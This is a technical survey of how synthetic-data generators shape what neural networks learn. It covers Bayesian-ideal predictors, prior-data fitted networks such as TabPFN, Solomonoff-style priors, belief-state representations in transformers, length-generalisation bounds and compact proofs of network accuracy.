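Consider a generator that picks one of two coins and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. If the generator picks them equally often, the best prediction after two heads follows in three steps:

1. The biased coin gives two heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the fair coin with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. The posterior probability of the biased coin is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.25) = 0.76, which leaves 0.24 for the fair coin.
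3. The probability of a third head is 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.81.

Now suppose the generator picks the fair coin nine times as often as the biased coin. The posterior probability of the biased coin is (0.1 × 0.81)/(0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.26, and the probability of a third head falls to 0.61.

| Heads seen so far, with no tails | Prediction if the coins are equally likely | Prediction if the fair coin is nine times as likely |
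|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Two ideal networks, one trained on each generator, would therefore generalise differently from the same two heads, even if their architecture, optimiser and loss were identical. The generator sets the inductive bias, and its effect is largest when the network has seen only a few tosses.

The training code doesn't need to include Bayes' rule, because the network only has to match frequencies. Out of 1,000 sequences from the first generator, about 530 begin with two heads and about 427 begin with three, so a third head follows the first two with probability 427/530, or 0.81. A network that predicted 0.61 after two heads would have an excess loss of 0.13 bits on the third toss, which is the KL divergence between the two predictions.

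The formula for ξ also limits the extra loss from not knowing the rule. Since ξ(x) is a sum that includes w(r) p(x | r), it is never smaller than that term. Taking logarithms, the ideal predictor's total loss on any sequence is at most log₂(1/w(r)) bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the rule from the start. For the biased coin, the bound is 1 bit under the first generator and 3.3 bits under the second, however many tosses there are. If each of the 1,000 random networks that Guo and colleagues used to generate data is equally likely, the extra loss from not knowing which one generated a sequence is at most 10 bits.

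The ideal network adapts to the coin while its weights stay fixed, which is an example of in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that large language models do something similar with text, where the hidden variable is a concept that runs through a whole document. In their account, when a prompt contains several worked examples, the model infers the concept they share and uses it to continue the text.

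Xie and colleagues tested this on a small synthetic data set with known hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs learned from examples in their input, and larger models did this better than smaller ones with the same training loss. The models also reproduced some quirks of large language models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples. This shows that training on hidden-concept data is enough to produce in-context learning. It is weaker evidence about models trained on web text, because nobody can write down the concepts behind that text or their probabilities. Genewein and colleagues report that web-trained models fail at least one test of Bayesian consistency.

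### From exact formulas to real tables

If someone can calculate ξ, they can compare a trained network with it directly. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) did this in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* for networks that read small data sets instead of text. Their generator draws a random function, then some data points from it. The network sees most of the points in full and must predict the missing values of the others. After training, it makes predictions for a real data set in a single pass, without changing its weights. Müller and colleagues call such a network a prior-data fitted network (PFN), because a person chooses the prior by writing the generator.

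The first experiments used Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model of smooth functions for which a formula gives the exact Bayesian prediction. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and they got closer as the network trained on more synthetic data sets.

Next, they also randomized the smoothness and scale of the functions, which leaves no exact formula for the right answer. They could still rank methods by their closeness to that answer, because the expected loss equals the KL divergence from it plus a constant that is the same for all methods. The PFN came closer than two standard approximations and was at least 200 times faster.

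In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for next-token prediction. They generated each sequence from a random tree that determined how many earlier bits affect the next one, and how. An older algorithm, context tree weighting, computes the exact Bayesian prediction for such data. The largest transformer matched it on sequences of the training length, and the largest LSTM came close.

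Other comparisons also found that transformers approximate Bayesian inference well when the prior is simple. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer trained with 2, 5 or 10 possible sources came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator. But in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), a ten-layer transformer had more difficulty approximating the estimator as the number of dimensions and possible sources increased.

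The most practical use of this method so far is TabPFN, a network for tables such as patient records or chemical measurements. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. Its generator builds each table as follows:

1. It draws overall properties, such as the number of rows and columns, and then a random graph that determines which quantities influence which others.
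2. It feeds random numbers into the graph. Each link transforms its input with, for example, a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds some noise.
3. It picks some points in the graph as the table's columns and one as the target to predict.
4. It distorts the results to imitate real tables, which often have skewed or rounded values.

TabPFN trained on about 100 million such tables for two weeks on eight graphics cards. Hollmann and colleagues then tested it on 57 real data sets with up to 10,000 rows. On the classification tasks, it scored 0.939 with default settings, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest older method. These scores run from 0 for the worst method on each data set to 1 for the best, so a small difference in accuracy can look large. Still, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours.

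The Bayesian result covers only tables from the generator, so it does not imply this success. The success shows that the random graphs resemble small real tables closely enough for the prior to be useful. The resemblance may be weaker in some fields. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, a later study, found no overall advantage for such networks on medical data.

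The theory is also easier to apply to TabPFN than to a pre-pretrained language model, because TabPFN has no later training phase that could weaken the prior it learned from synthetic data.

### A prior over all programs

Nobody knows a generator for natural language, so one might choose a prior broad enough to include any source. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in the 1960s. It covers every computer program and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. Not knowing the program then adds at most about ℓ bits to the total prediction loss. For example, if the shortest program for an endless sequence has N bits, Solomonoff's predictor makes fewer than N errors over the whole sequence.

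No computer can calculate this predictor, since that would require running every program, including those that never stop. Grau-Moya and colleagues approximated it by training networks on the output of random programs. They used a language with seven instructions, ran each program for 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They proved that a network trained on such data would converge to Solomonoff's prior if the limits on length and running time grew without bound. The proof also assumes unlimited data, enough capacity and an optimiser that finds the best weights, which they call unrealistic.

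All the networks predicted the random programs' output better than a rough bound based on each program's length. The ideal performance isn't known exactly, so we can't say how close the networks came to it. Transformers trained on this data also got slightly better at 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings, so some of what they learned helped with other tasks.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, replaced the programs with LSTMs with random weights, which run much faster on graphics cards. An LSTM reads random characters and writes a new sequence, which is partly predictable because one fixed network produced it. Another random LSTM can then process that output. Bloem proved that each further pass keeps every source from the previous pass in the mixture, and that after enough passes the mixture includes the output of any program with a limited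 running time. But each pass also multiplies the guaranteed weight of the earlier sources by a constant below one, so the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of passes.

Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million such sequences and tested them, without training on text, on Wikipedia, a German book and two collections of code. They predicted all four better than chance. They also did better than Markov models, which were fitted to the same passage and predict each character from the few before it. Larger transformers did better still. But the transformers failed to learn some very simple patterns, such as six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse. A predictor close to Solomonoff's would find this rule quickly, so Bloem calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement.

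The larger difficulty is that a prior over all programs gives very little weight to any particular one. A program that writes English would be extremely long, so its weight would be tiny. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that random programs don't favour the tasks that people care about, whereas web text does. They proved that one can change the programs' probabilities a great deal without losing universality, which leaves room for a better choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a more basic objection by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who found that no computable approximation can keep any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor.

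### Rare rules and unfamiliar inputs

A trained network always falls somewhat short of ξ, because its capacity is limited and the optimiser doesn't find the best weights. Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that if the network's expected loss per sequence is η bits above the minimum, the extra prediction error, averaged over the generator's rules, is at most of the order of η. For a single rule r, however, it can be as large as about η/w(r).

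A low average loss is good evidence about common rules but poor evidence about rare ones, which contribute little to the average. If the generator uses a rule once in 1,000 sequences, the network can lose 10 extra bits on that rule and its average loss per sequence will rise by only 0.01 bits. Li and Teng proved that for Solomonoff's prior, errors of this size are possible for infinitely many sources. The possible error doubles with each additional bit of program length.

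Li and Teng also studied what happens when the proportions of the rules change between training and use. If no rule becomes more than C times as common, the total error grows by at most on the order of log C + Cη. For example, C = 5 if the biased coin's share rises from 0.1 in training to 0.5 in use. Someone who controls the generator can reduce this risk by giving more weight to rules that are rare but important. Li and Teng suggest doing the same for web text by adding synthetic data for tasks it underrepresents.

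Inputs from outside the generator are a bigger problem, and they come in two kinds. In the first, the network can read the input but the true rule isn't on the list. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.2. As the tosses accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the fair coin, which is the closer of the two, and the ideal prediction approaches 0.5 rather than 0.2. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that no prompt can make an ideal predictor settle on a task to which its training data gave zero probability.

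In the second kind, the generator could never have written the input, for example because it contains a symbol other than heads or tails. Bayes' rule then requires dividing by zero, and the training loss doesn't constrain what the network does. Müller and colleagues therefore limit their proof of exact agreement to inputs for which the prior defines an answer. The second kind also includes sequences longer than any in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers matched the exact answer at the original length but failed on sequences four times as long. The LSTMs did better, so the outcome depended on the architecture, which the Bayesian result doesn't take into account.

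The bracket generator gives every English sentence a probability of zero, so the result implies nothing about how a network trained only on brackets should handle English.

### A prior in the starting weights

All the networks described so far adapt to a new rule by reading their input, while their weights stay fixed. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes an alternative closer to pre-pretraining, in which a network's initial weights are the prior and the network adapts through further training.

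McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used it in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They wanted a network that learns languages from few examples, as a Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi does. Their generator combines a few basic operations, such as "one or more copies of", into definitions of formal languages, and it favours short definitions. Training repeats the following steps:

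1. The program draws a language and writes two sets of strings in it.
2. A copy of the network trains on the first set.
3. The program measures the copy's errors on the second set.
4. It changes the original network's weights so that a fresh copy would make fewer errors after the same training.

This procedure, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), optimizes a model's weights as a starting point for further learning. Ordinary pretraining optimizes them to predict the data, and any effect on later learning is a by-product. Pre-pretraining on brackets relies on this by-product. McCoy and Griffiths also tried ordinary pretraining for their purpose, but it did not work well.

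They tested an LSTM on 56 formal languages that it had not seen. It learned them from about as few examples as the Bayesian model, while a network with random initial weights needed about ten times as many. They then trained it on up to 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children:

| Network | Share of the English data | Perplexity with random initial weights | Perplexity with meta-trained weights |
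|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1/32 | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Large | 1/2 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| Large | All | 19.75 | 19.67 |

In the large network, the improvement shrank from 3% to 0.4% when the amount of English doubled. The first row shows the biggest gain among all the sizes and amounts McCoy and Griffiths tried. Less English didn't always mean a larger gain, since large networks with very little English gained almost nothing. They suspect that a large network needs a certain amount of English before it can use a bias learned from ten-symbol languages.

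*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes the Bayesian reading. A prior in the usual sense is a distribution over hypotheses, and it affects the result however long learning continues. Initial weights are a single hypothesis, and the loss in later training has no term for them. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes over each language's strings. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55 passes, the network increasingly memorised its examples, and its loss on new strings rose.

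Stopping early keeps a network's weights near their starting point, which one could argue acts as a prior. Well and colleagues respond that the mathematical result behind this argument covers linear regression with a Gaussian prior over the weights, and that nothing guarantees that early stopping in an LSTM matches the intended prior. The experimenters also chose the number of passes, rather than having MAML determine it.

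They also found that the original score was too lenient, since it was based on only the 25 most frequent strings. They trained the network on 1,000 strings made of n a's followed by n b's, with n no larger than 16. The network got a perfect score, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38. The Bayesian model had learned the rule, so it would be right for any n.

The same experiment suggests that the initial weights contain something useful. After only ten training strings, with n no larger than 4, the network was right up to n = 51, which it could hardly have memorised from such short strings. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) argue in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that meta-training builds basic mechanisms, such as counters, that later training can find and use more easily than in a random network. On this view, the best synthetic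 data is whatever requires the most useful mechanisms, and how often the generator favours simple rules matters less. An imperfect counter would explain why the network succeeds on strings much longer than those it trained on but eventually fails as n grows.

### The second phase has its own optimum

When a pre-pretrained model moves on to text, its expected loss becomes the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence between the text and the model's predictions. The generator's prior w(r) does not appear in this sum, so the lowest possible loss is the same wherever training starts. With unlimited text, enough capacity and an optimiser that always finds the minimum, a model first trained on brackets would end up making the same predictions about text as one that was not. The synthetic phase can therefore affect text predictions only because the text is finite and the starting weights influence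 where the optimiser ends up.

Bloem's experiments illustrate this. He continued training one of his pretrained models on Wikipedia or Linux source code and compared it with the same model started from random weights. Both reached a similar loss, but the pretrained model reached it about a million sequences sooner. Pretraining had already used 20 million synthetic sequences, so it is worthwhile only if many later models reuse it. At a higher learning rate, the two models converged to exactly the same loss, although training was sometimes unstable.

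Stern and colleagues' gains followed the same pattern, disappearing with more text under the best initialisation. Cheng, Yamaguchi and their colleagues still measured gains after about 100 billion tokens. That is also compatible with the argument, which concerns a limit that no real run reaches and doesn't imply how quickly the advantage fades.

A Bayesian learner's prior also loses influence as data accumulates, but at a rate we can calculate. In the coin example, the choice of prior changes the prediction by 0.20 after two heads and by 0.01 after ten. No comparable formula exists for the influence of a network's starting weights, which depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the shape of the loss around those weights, so experimenters have to measure it. Genewein and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a change to the prior itself. By the same logic, billions of tokens of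 text should mostly replace the prior from a short synthetic phase.

The argument is weakest for inputs that rarely or never appear in text. Many sets of weights can predict ordinary text almost equally well but give different predictions on unusual inputs, and the initial weights may determine which set the optimiser finds. Li and Teng's result allows for such differences even when the average loss is very low. This may be why Mita and colleagues' models still differed on reversed English after long training on ordinary text.

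An experimenter can keep the generator in the loss throughout training by mixing its sequences into the text. Suppose 5% of the training sequences are brackets and 95% are English. The best predictor is then a mixture of the two sources, but after the first English word, the posterior probability of brackets is zero, and the best predictions are the same as if the training data had contained no brackets. Mixing can therefore improve text predictions only by helping the network learn, as a separate first phase does. In Stern and colleagues' runs, mixing brought no clear advantage.

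## Predicting and proving behaviour from a known data source

The Bayesian result describes a perfect learner, so knowing the generator may not help predict what a real network does. Researchers have tried to use this knowledge to predict what a network represents internally, which of several strategies it adopts, whether it handles inputs longer than those in training, and how often it is right. Many of these predictions have been accurate, but nearly all of them concern small networks trained only on the generator's output.

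### Belief states inside a network

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) generates data with hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM moves between a few hidden states and writes a token at each move, with fixed probabilities. One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. In state A it writes 0 and moves to B, in B it writes 1 and moves to C, and in C it writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to A.

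Someone who starts reading in the middle of the output sees the tokens but doesn't know the state. The best they can do is keep a probability for each state, called a belief state, and update it with every token. If η is the row of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of writing token x while moving from one given state to another, Bayes' rule gives

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total probability of x.

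| Tokens seen | A | B | C | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| `1` | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| `1 0` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| `1 0 0` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the 1 came either from B, with probability 1/3, or from C, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the generator is now twice as likely to be in C as in A.

A reader who has seen no tokens and a reader who has seen `1 0` make the same prediction for the next token, but their belief states differ. If the next token is 0, the reader who has seen `1 0` knows that a 1 must follow, while the other gives 1 a probability of 2/3. A network that stored only its next-token probabilities would lose information needed for later predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore predicted that a well-trained transformer would represent the whole belief state.

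When a generator has three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. For one such generator, Mess3, the points that a reader can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded the 64 numbers that its last layer produced at each position. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that estimates the belief state as a weighted sum of these numbers. The estimates reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

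A flexible enough probe can find patterns that a network doesn't contain, so the study included several checks. Shuffling which belief state belonged to which input made the estimates collapse to the centre of the triangle. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone didn't produce it.

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so the experiment can't show which of the two the network represents. A generator that writes two random bits and then their XOR (1 if they differ, 0 if they match) can distinguish the two, because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-token probabilities (R² =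 0.31). The probe needed activations from all layers, because no single layer contained the full belief state.

The shape of the fractal is an unusually specific prediction about a network's internals, derived from the generator alone. Part of the prediction had to be true, since a network can't reach the lowest loss if it discards information it will need later. But the network could have stored this information in another form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the belief state linearly. They also didn't test whether their trained networks use the representation to make predictions.

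Later work extended the result to other networks and generators. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, and interprets attention as moving information within the triangle. Real data depends on many hidden variables, and a single belief state over all their combinations would soon become too large. Ten variables with three values each have 59,049 combinations. The follow-up study *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers keep a separate belief state for each variable, according to Jerpelea's summary in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026). In this example, the separate belief states would take only 30 numbers.

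### Belief states in models trained on text

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six ordinary open models, such as Qwen3.5-9B. Here the known source generated the prompts, not the training data. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from one HMM, whose rules the models had to infer from the letters. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM.

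Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use these representations. They changed the part of the internal state that encodes the belief so that it matched a different belief state. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implies, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

The high R² values overstate how well the theory fits. For three of the four families of HMM, probes also did surprisingly well on sequences where each letter depended at most on the previous one, though usually less well than on the full HMM's output. Changing the belief also changes the next-token probabilities it implies, which may be what moved the predictions. The study covers 40 HMMs chosen partly because the models predict them well. Even so, Qwen3.5-9B's final predictions were typically only about as accurate as a formula that uses the last three to five letters.

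Jerpelea instead put a known hidden variable into the training text. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary-looking documents while a program pushed its internal state in one of eight directions. At each token, the direction had a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours on a ring. The program recorded the switches and could compute the model's probabilities for every direction, so the exact belief state was available at each token.

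A transformer with 110 million weights was then trained on about 102 million tokens of this text. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from each direction's effect on the words, and only a little from the order of the ring. Probes identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer.

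These fits are much weaker than those for networks trained only on HMM output. The planted variable contributed 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, so the network could gain little by tracking it. Predictions from a known source probably become less accurate as that source explains less of the data.

### How many rules a network needs before it generalises

The Bayesian theory is ambiguous when a generator reuses a fixed list of rules, such as the 1,000 random networks Guo and colleagues used, because the list itself came from a broader process. A network trained on the data could learn either the listed rules, which gives the lowest possible loss, or a method that works for any rule the broader process could produce.

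Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which of the two a transformer learns. A rule is a vector w of eight numbers, and each sequence contains up to 16 examples of an input x and a result y = w·x + noise. The experimenters drew M rules from a normal distribution and used only these in training. Both ideal predictors have exact formulas:

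- The memorising predictor averages the M training rules. It gives rule i a weight proportional to exp(−Σ(y − w_i·x)² / 2σ²), where the sum runs over the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise.
- The generalising predictor allows any w. It estimates ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, a standard method called ridge regression, where X and y collect the examples so far and I is the identity matrix.

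For example, suppose each rule is a single slope and the training list contains only slopes 1 and 3. Given many examples with slope 2.5, the memorising predictor settles on 3, the closest slope in the list, while the generalising predictor approaches 2.5.

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new rules. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences made the transformer more like the memorising predictor below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (16,384 and 32,768), and more like ridge regression above it. This shift towards ridge regression happened even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

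Rare exposure to each rule can't easily explain this. A standard run had 128 million sequences, so with 32,768 rules the transformer saw each one about 3,900 times. In a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² rules, and four times as much training didn't change it.

The threshold grew only modestly as the problem got harder, to about 2¹⁵ rules for vectors of 16 numbers and 2¹⁶ for vectors of 32, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially. The threshold also depended on the network and its training. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, lowered it, while extra layers raised it in the smaller transformer. Knowing the generator's exact probabilities is therefore not enough to predict what a network learns from it.

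### Predicting the choice between two strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this dependence into a formula. They assume that a network's output is a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictors. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^−η), with

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2.

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data. K_M and K_G measure how complex the two predictors are. True complexity can't be computed, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data each predictor needs with several standard programs and used the smallest result. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour.

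Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term outweighs the loss term and the network behaves more like the simpler, generalising predictor. As training continues, the loss term grows until the network behaves more like the memorising predictor. With a longer list of rules, K_M is larger and ΔL is usually smaller, which delays the switch. A network can therefore learn to handle new rules and later lose the ability.

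Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and a simpler problem in which a network estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They fitted the formula's three constants using some combinations of training length and number of rules, then compared its predictions with the outputs of networks trained under those and other conditions. For regression, it predicted the networks' outputs with an average R² of 0.97.

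The formula also implies when the switch occurs. Setting η to zero gives

N* = [(K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2 / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

For example, if α is 0.5, doubling the ratio in the brackets quadruples the training time before the switch. In the urn experiments, this time grew faster than linearly with the number of rules, though the last two measurements deviated from the predicted curve.

The two studies disagree about networks above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that further training brings them closer to ridge regression. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly back towards memorising even when the list was long. The threshold may mark the point where the switch to memorising takes longer than anyone has trained. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues also allows the generalising strategy to last indefinitely in practice, because with enough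 rules the two predictors give nearly the same outputs, so ΔL approaches zero and N* becomes very large.

The formula doesn't predict a strategy from the generator alone, because fitting its constants requires first training networks on the problem. It also needs a list of candidate strategies, which nobody can write down for web text. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) shows how such a list can be incomplete. Its task allowed a network either to recall answers from its weights or to work them out from the input, but after long training the network ended up using an unexpected combination of the two.

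### Which rules extend to longer inputs

A network trained on strings of up to 50 symbols may fail on strings of 100, even if the same rule applies. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, link success on longer strings to whether the rule has a program in C-RASP, the small counting language used earlier to classify bracket languages. Their theorem describes an idealised learner:

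1. It considers transformers that accept inputs of up to n symbols.
2. It keeps those that match the correct rule on every input of up to n/2 symbols.
3. From these it picks one of the simplest, where more layers, larger weights, higher precision and attention between distant positions all count as less simple.

If the rule has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols once n is large enough. In the proof, the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so beyond a certain length only correct ones remain.

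No real training run matches the ideal learner, which fits every possible short input. With two symbols, there are already 67 million strings of up to 25 symbols. Ordinary optimisers also don't minimise this measure of simplicity, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual initialisation has a similar effect. The theorem doesn't give the length at which the learner starts to succeed.

C-RASP nevertheless predicted the results of ordinary training very well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Of 17 regular languages, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The programs could use counts and limited information about position. The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. One of the failures was parity, the task of checking whether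 a string contains an even number of a's, which a machine with only two states can solve.

C-RASP also predicted whether transformers would succeed or fail on eight algorithmic tasks. For example, transformers learned to copy strings longer than those in training when no symbol repeated, but not when symbols could repeat. The training settings were chosen partly by accuracy on inputs of up to 100 symbols, so only the results on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols are an independent test of the predictions.

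This prediction requires knowing the rule exactly, because someone has to find a program or prove that none exists. It also applies only to the task the network was trained on. Hu and colleagues used the same criterion to choose bracket languages for pre-pretraining, but there it predicted later performance on English much less reliably.

### How long and how many

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate how long the training strings must be, even for C-RASP programs that only count positions and then count the results. Such a program can encode an equation so that the program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If an algorithm could calculate the necessary length, testing every string up to that length would show whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians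 proved decades ago that no algorithm can decide this for every such equation.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, which removes the difficulty. For fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues proved that strings of length exponential in the program's size are enough, and that in the worst case at least one string of that length is necessary.

Program size also helps explain why transformers can fail to extend a task to longer strings even when it has a C-RASP program. Parity limited to strings with at most k a's has such a program for every k, but transformers fail to extend it even at k = 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proved that the number of training examples an ideal learner needs is at most exponential in the size of the program. For limited parity, the program grows with k, so the bound is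 exponential in k. A program that only checks whether a string has more than k a's needs to store the number k, which takes few digits, so the bound is polynomial in k. In the paper's experiments, transformers extended counting tasks of this kind to longer strings much better than limited parity.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the result is an upper bound. It guarantees that exponentially many examples are enough to learn limited parity, but does not prove that a transformer needs that many.

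Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, bound the error on longer strings in terms of both the number of training strings, N, and their maximum length, K:

error ≤ constant / (N × a(K)).

Here a(K) is the probability that K rolls of a die, with one side for each symbol in the alphabet, show a particular side at least C times. C is a length such that two networks of the given sizes must agree on every string if they agree on all strings up to that length. The die reflects how a fixed-precision transformer processes a string, passing through a series of stages and never returning to an earlier one. A training string that is too short may not reach the later stages, where two candidate rules differ.

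For an alphabet of two symbols and C = 10, the formula gives:

| Maximum training length | a(K) | Training strings needed, relative to very long strings |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | no guarantee |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.7 times |
| 30 | 0.979 | 1.02 times |

Increasing the string length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600, but increasing it from 20 to 30 reduces the number only a little further. In experiments with transformers, Henry and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of training tokens, training on longer strings can work much better than training on more strings.

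The main result assumes that the strings are uniformly random and that the learner draws random weights until it finds a network that fits every string. C can also be very large, because in the worst case it grows at least in proportion to the number of layers and to the number of values the network's arithmetic allows, which is about 65,000 for 16-bit numbers.

### Proving the accuracy of a trained network

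The length theorems describe what an idealised learner would produce. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements about particular networks whose weights ordinary training has already fixed. Each theorem has the form

E_{x∼D}[score of the network on x] ≥ b,

which means that the network's average score on inputs from the distribution D is at least b. A proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the average score, whatever the weights. The other is the result of running that calculation on the actual weights. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

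Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 weights. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (16.8 million) possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, and each additional number in the input multiplies the possible inputs by 64.

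A shorter proof depends on understanding how the networks work. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers barely matters. The proof uses this as follows:

1. Take the input `12 40 7 25`, for which the correct output is 40.
2. The head's output is a weighted average over the four numbers. The original input is in this sense a mixture of simpler ones, such as `12 40 12 25` and `7 40 7 25`, which keep the largest and last numbers and include at most one other.
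3. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all such simpler inputs, it must be right on the original.
4. The calculation therefore checks only combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000. It assumes the worst possible order, and if a simpler input fails, it counts every input that depends on it as wrong.

This proves that the average accuracy is at least 95.3%, using about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every input would need. The bound is lower than the true accuracy because the calculation counts some correct answers as wrong.

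Still shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers by treating parts of the network separately and assuming the worst case for each. This can make the guarantee much weaker than necessary. Suppose one part contributes 1 in case A and 5 in case B, while another contributes 6 in case A and 2 in case B. The true total is 7 in both cases, but adding the lowest value from each part gives 3. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst case.

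| Method | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, with averages moved | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with a crude error bound for the direct path to the output | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

Checking combinations of three numbers instead of every input shortens the proof by a factor of four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points. Bounds also tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simple description that the proof assumes. Understanding a network therefore helps to shorten the proof, but only to the extent that the description is accurate.

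The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Trained weights contain many small irregularities that nobody can explain. These mostly cancel out in practice, but without an explanation of why, a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the error the proof had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. In a network with many layers, such errors could grow at each layer.

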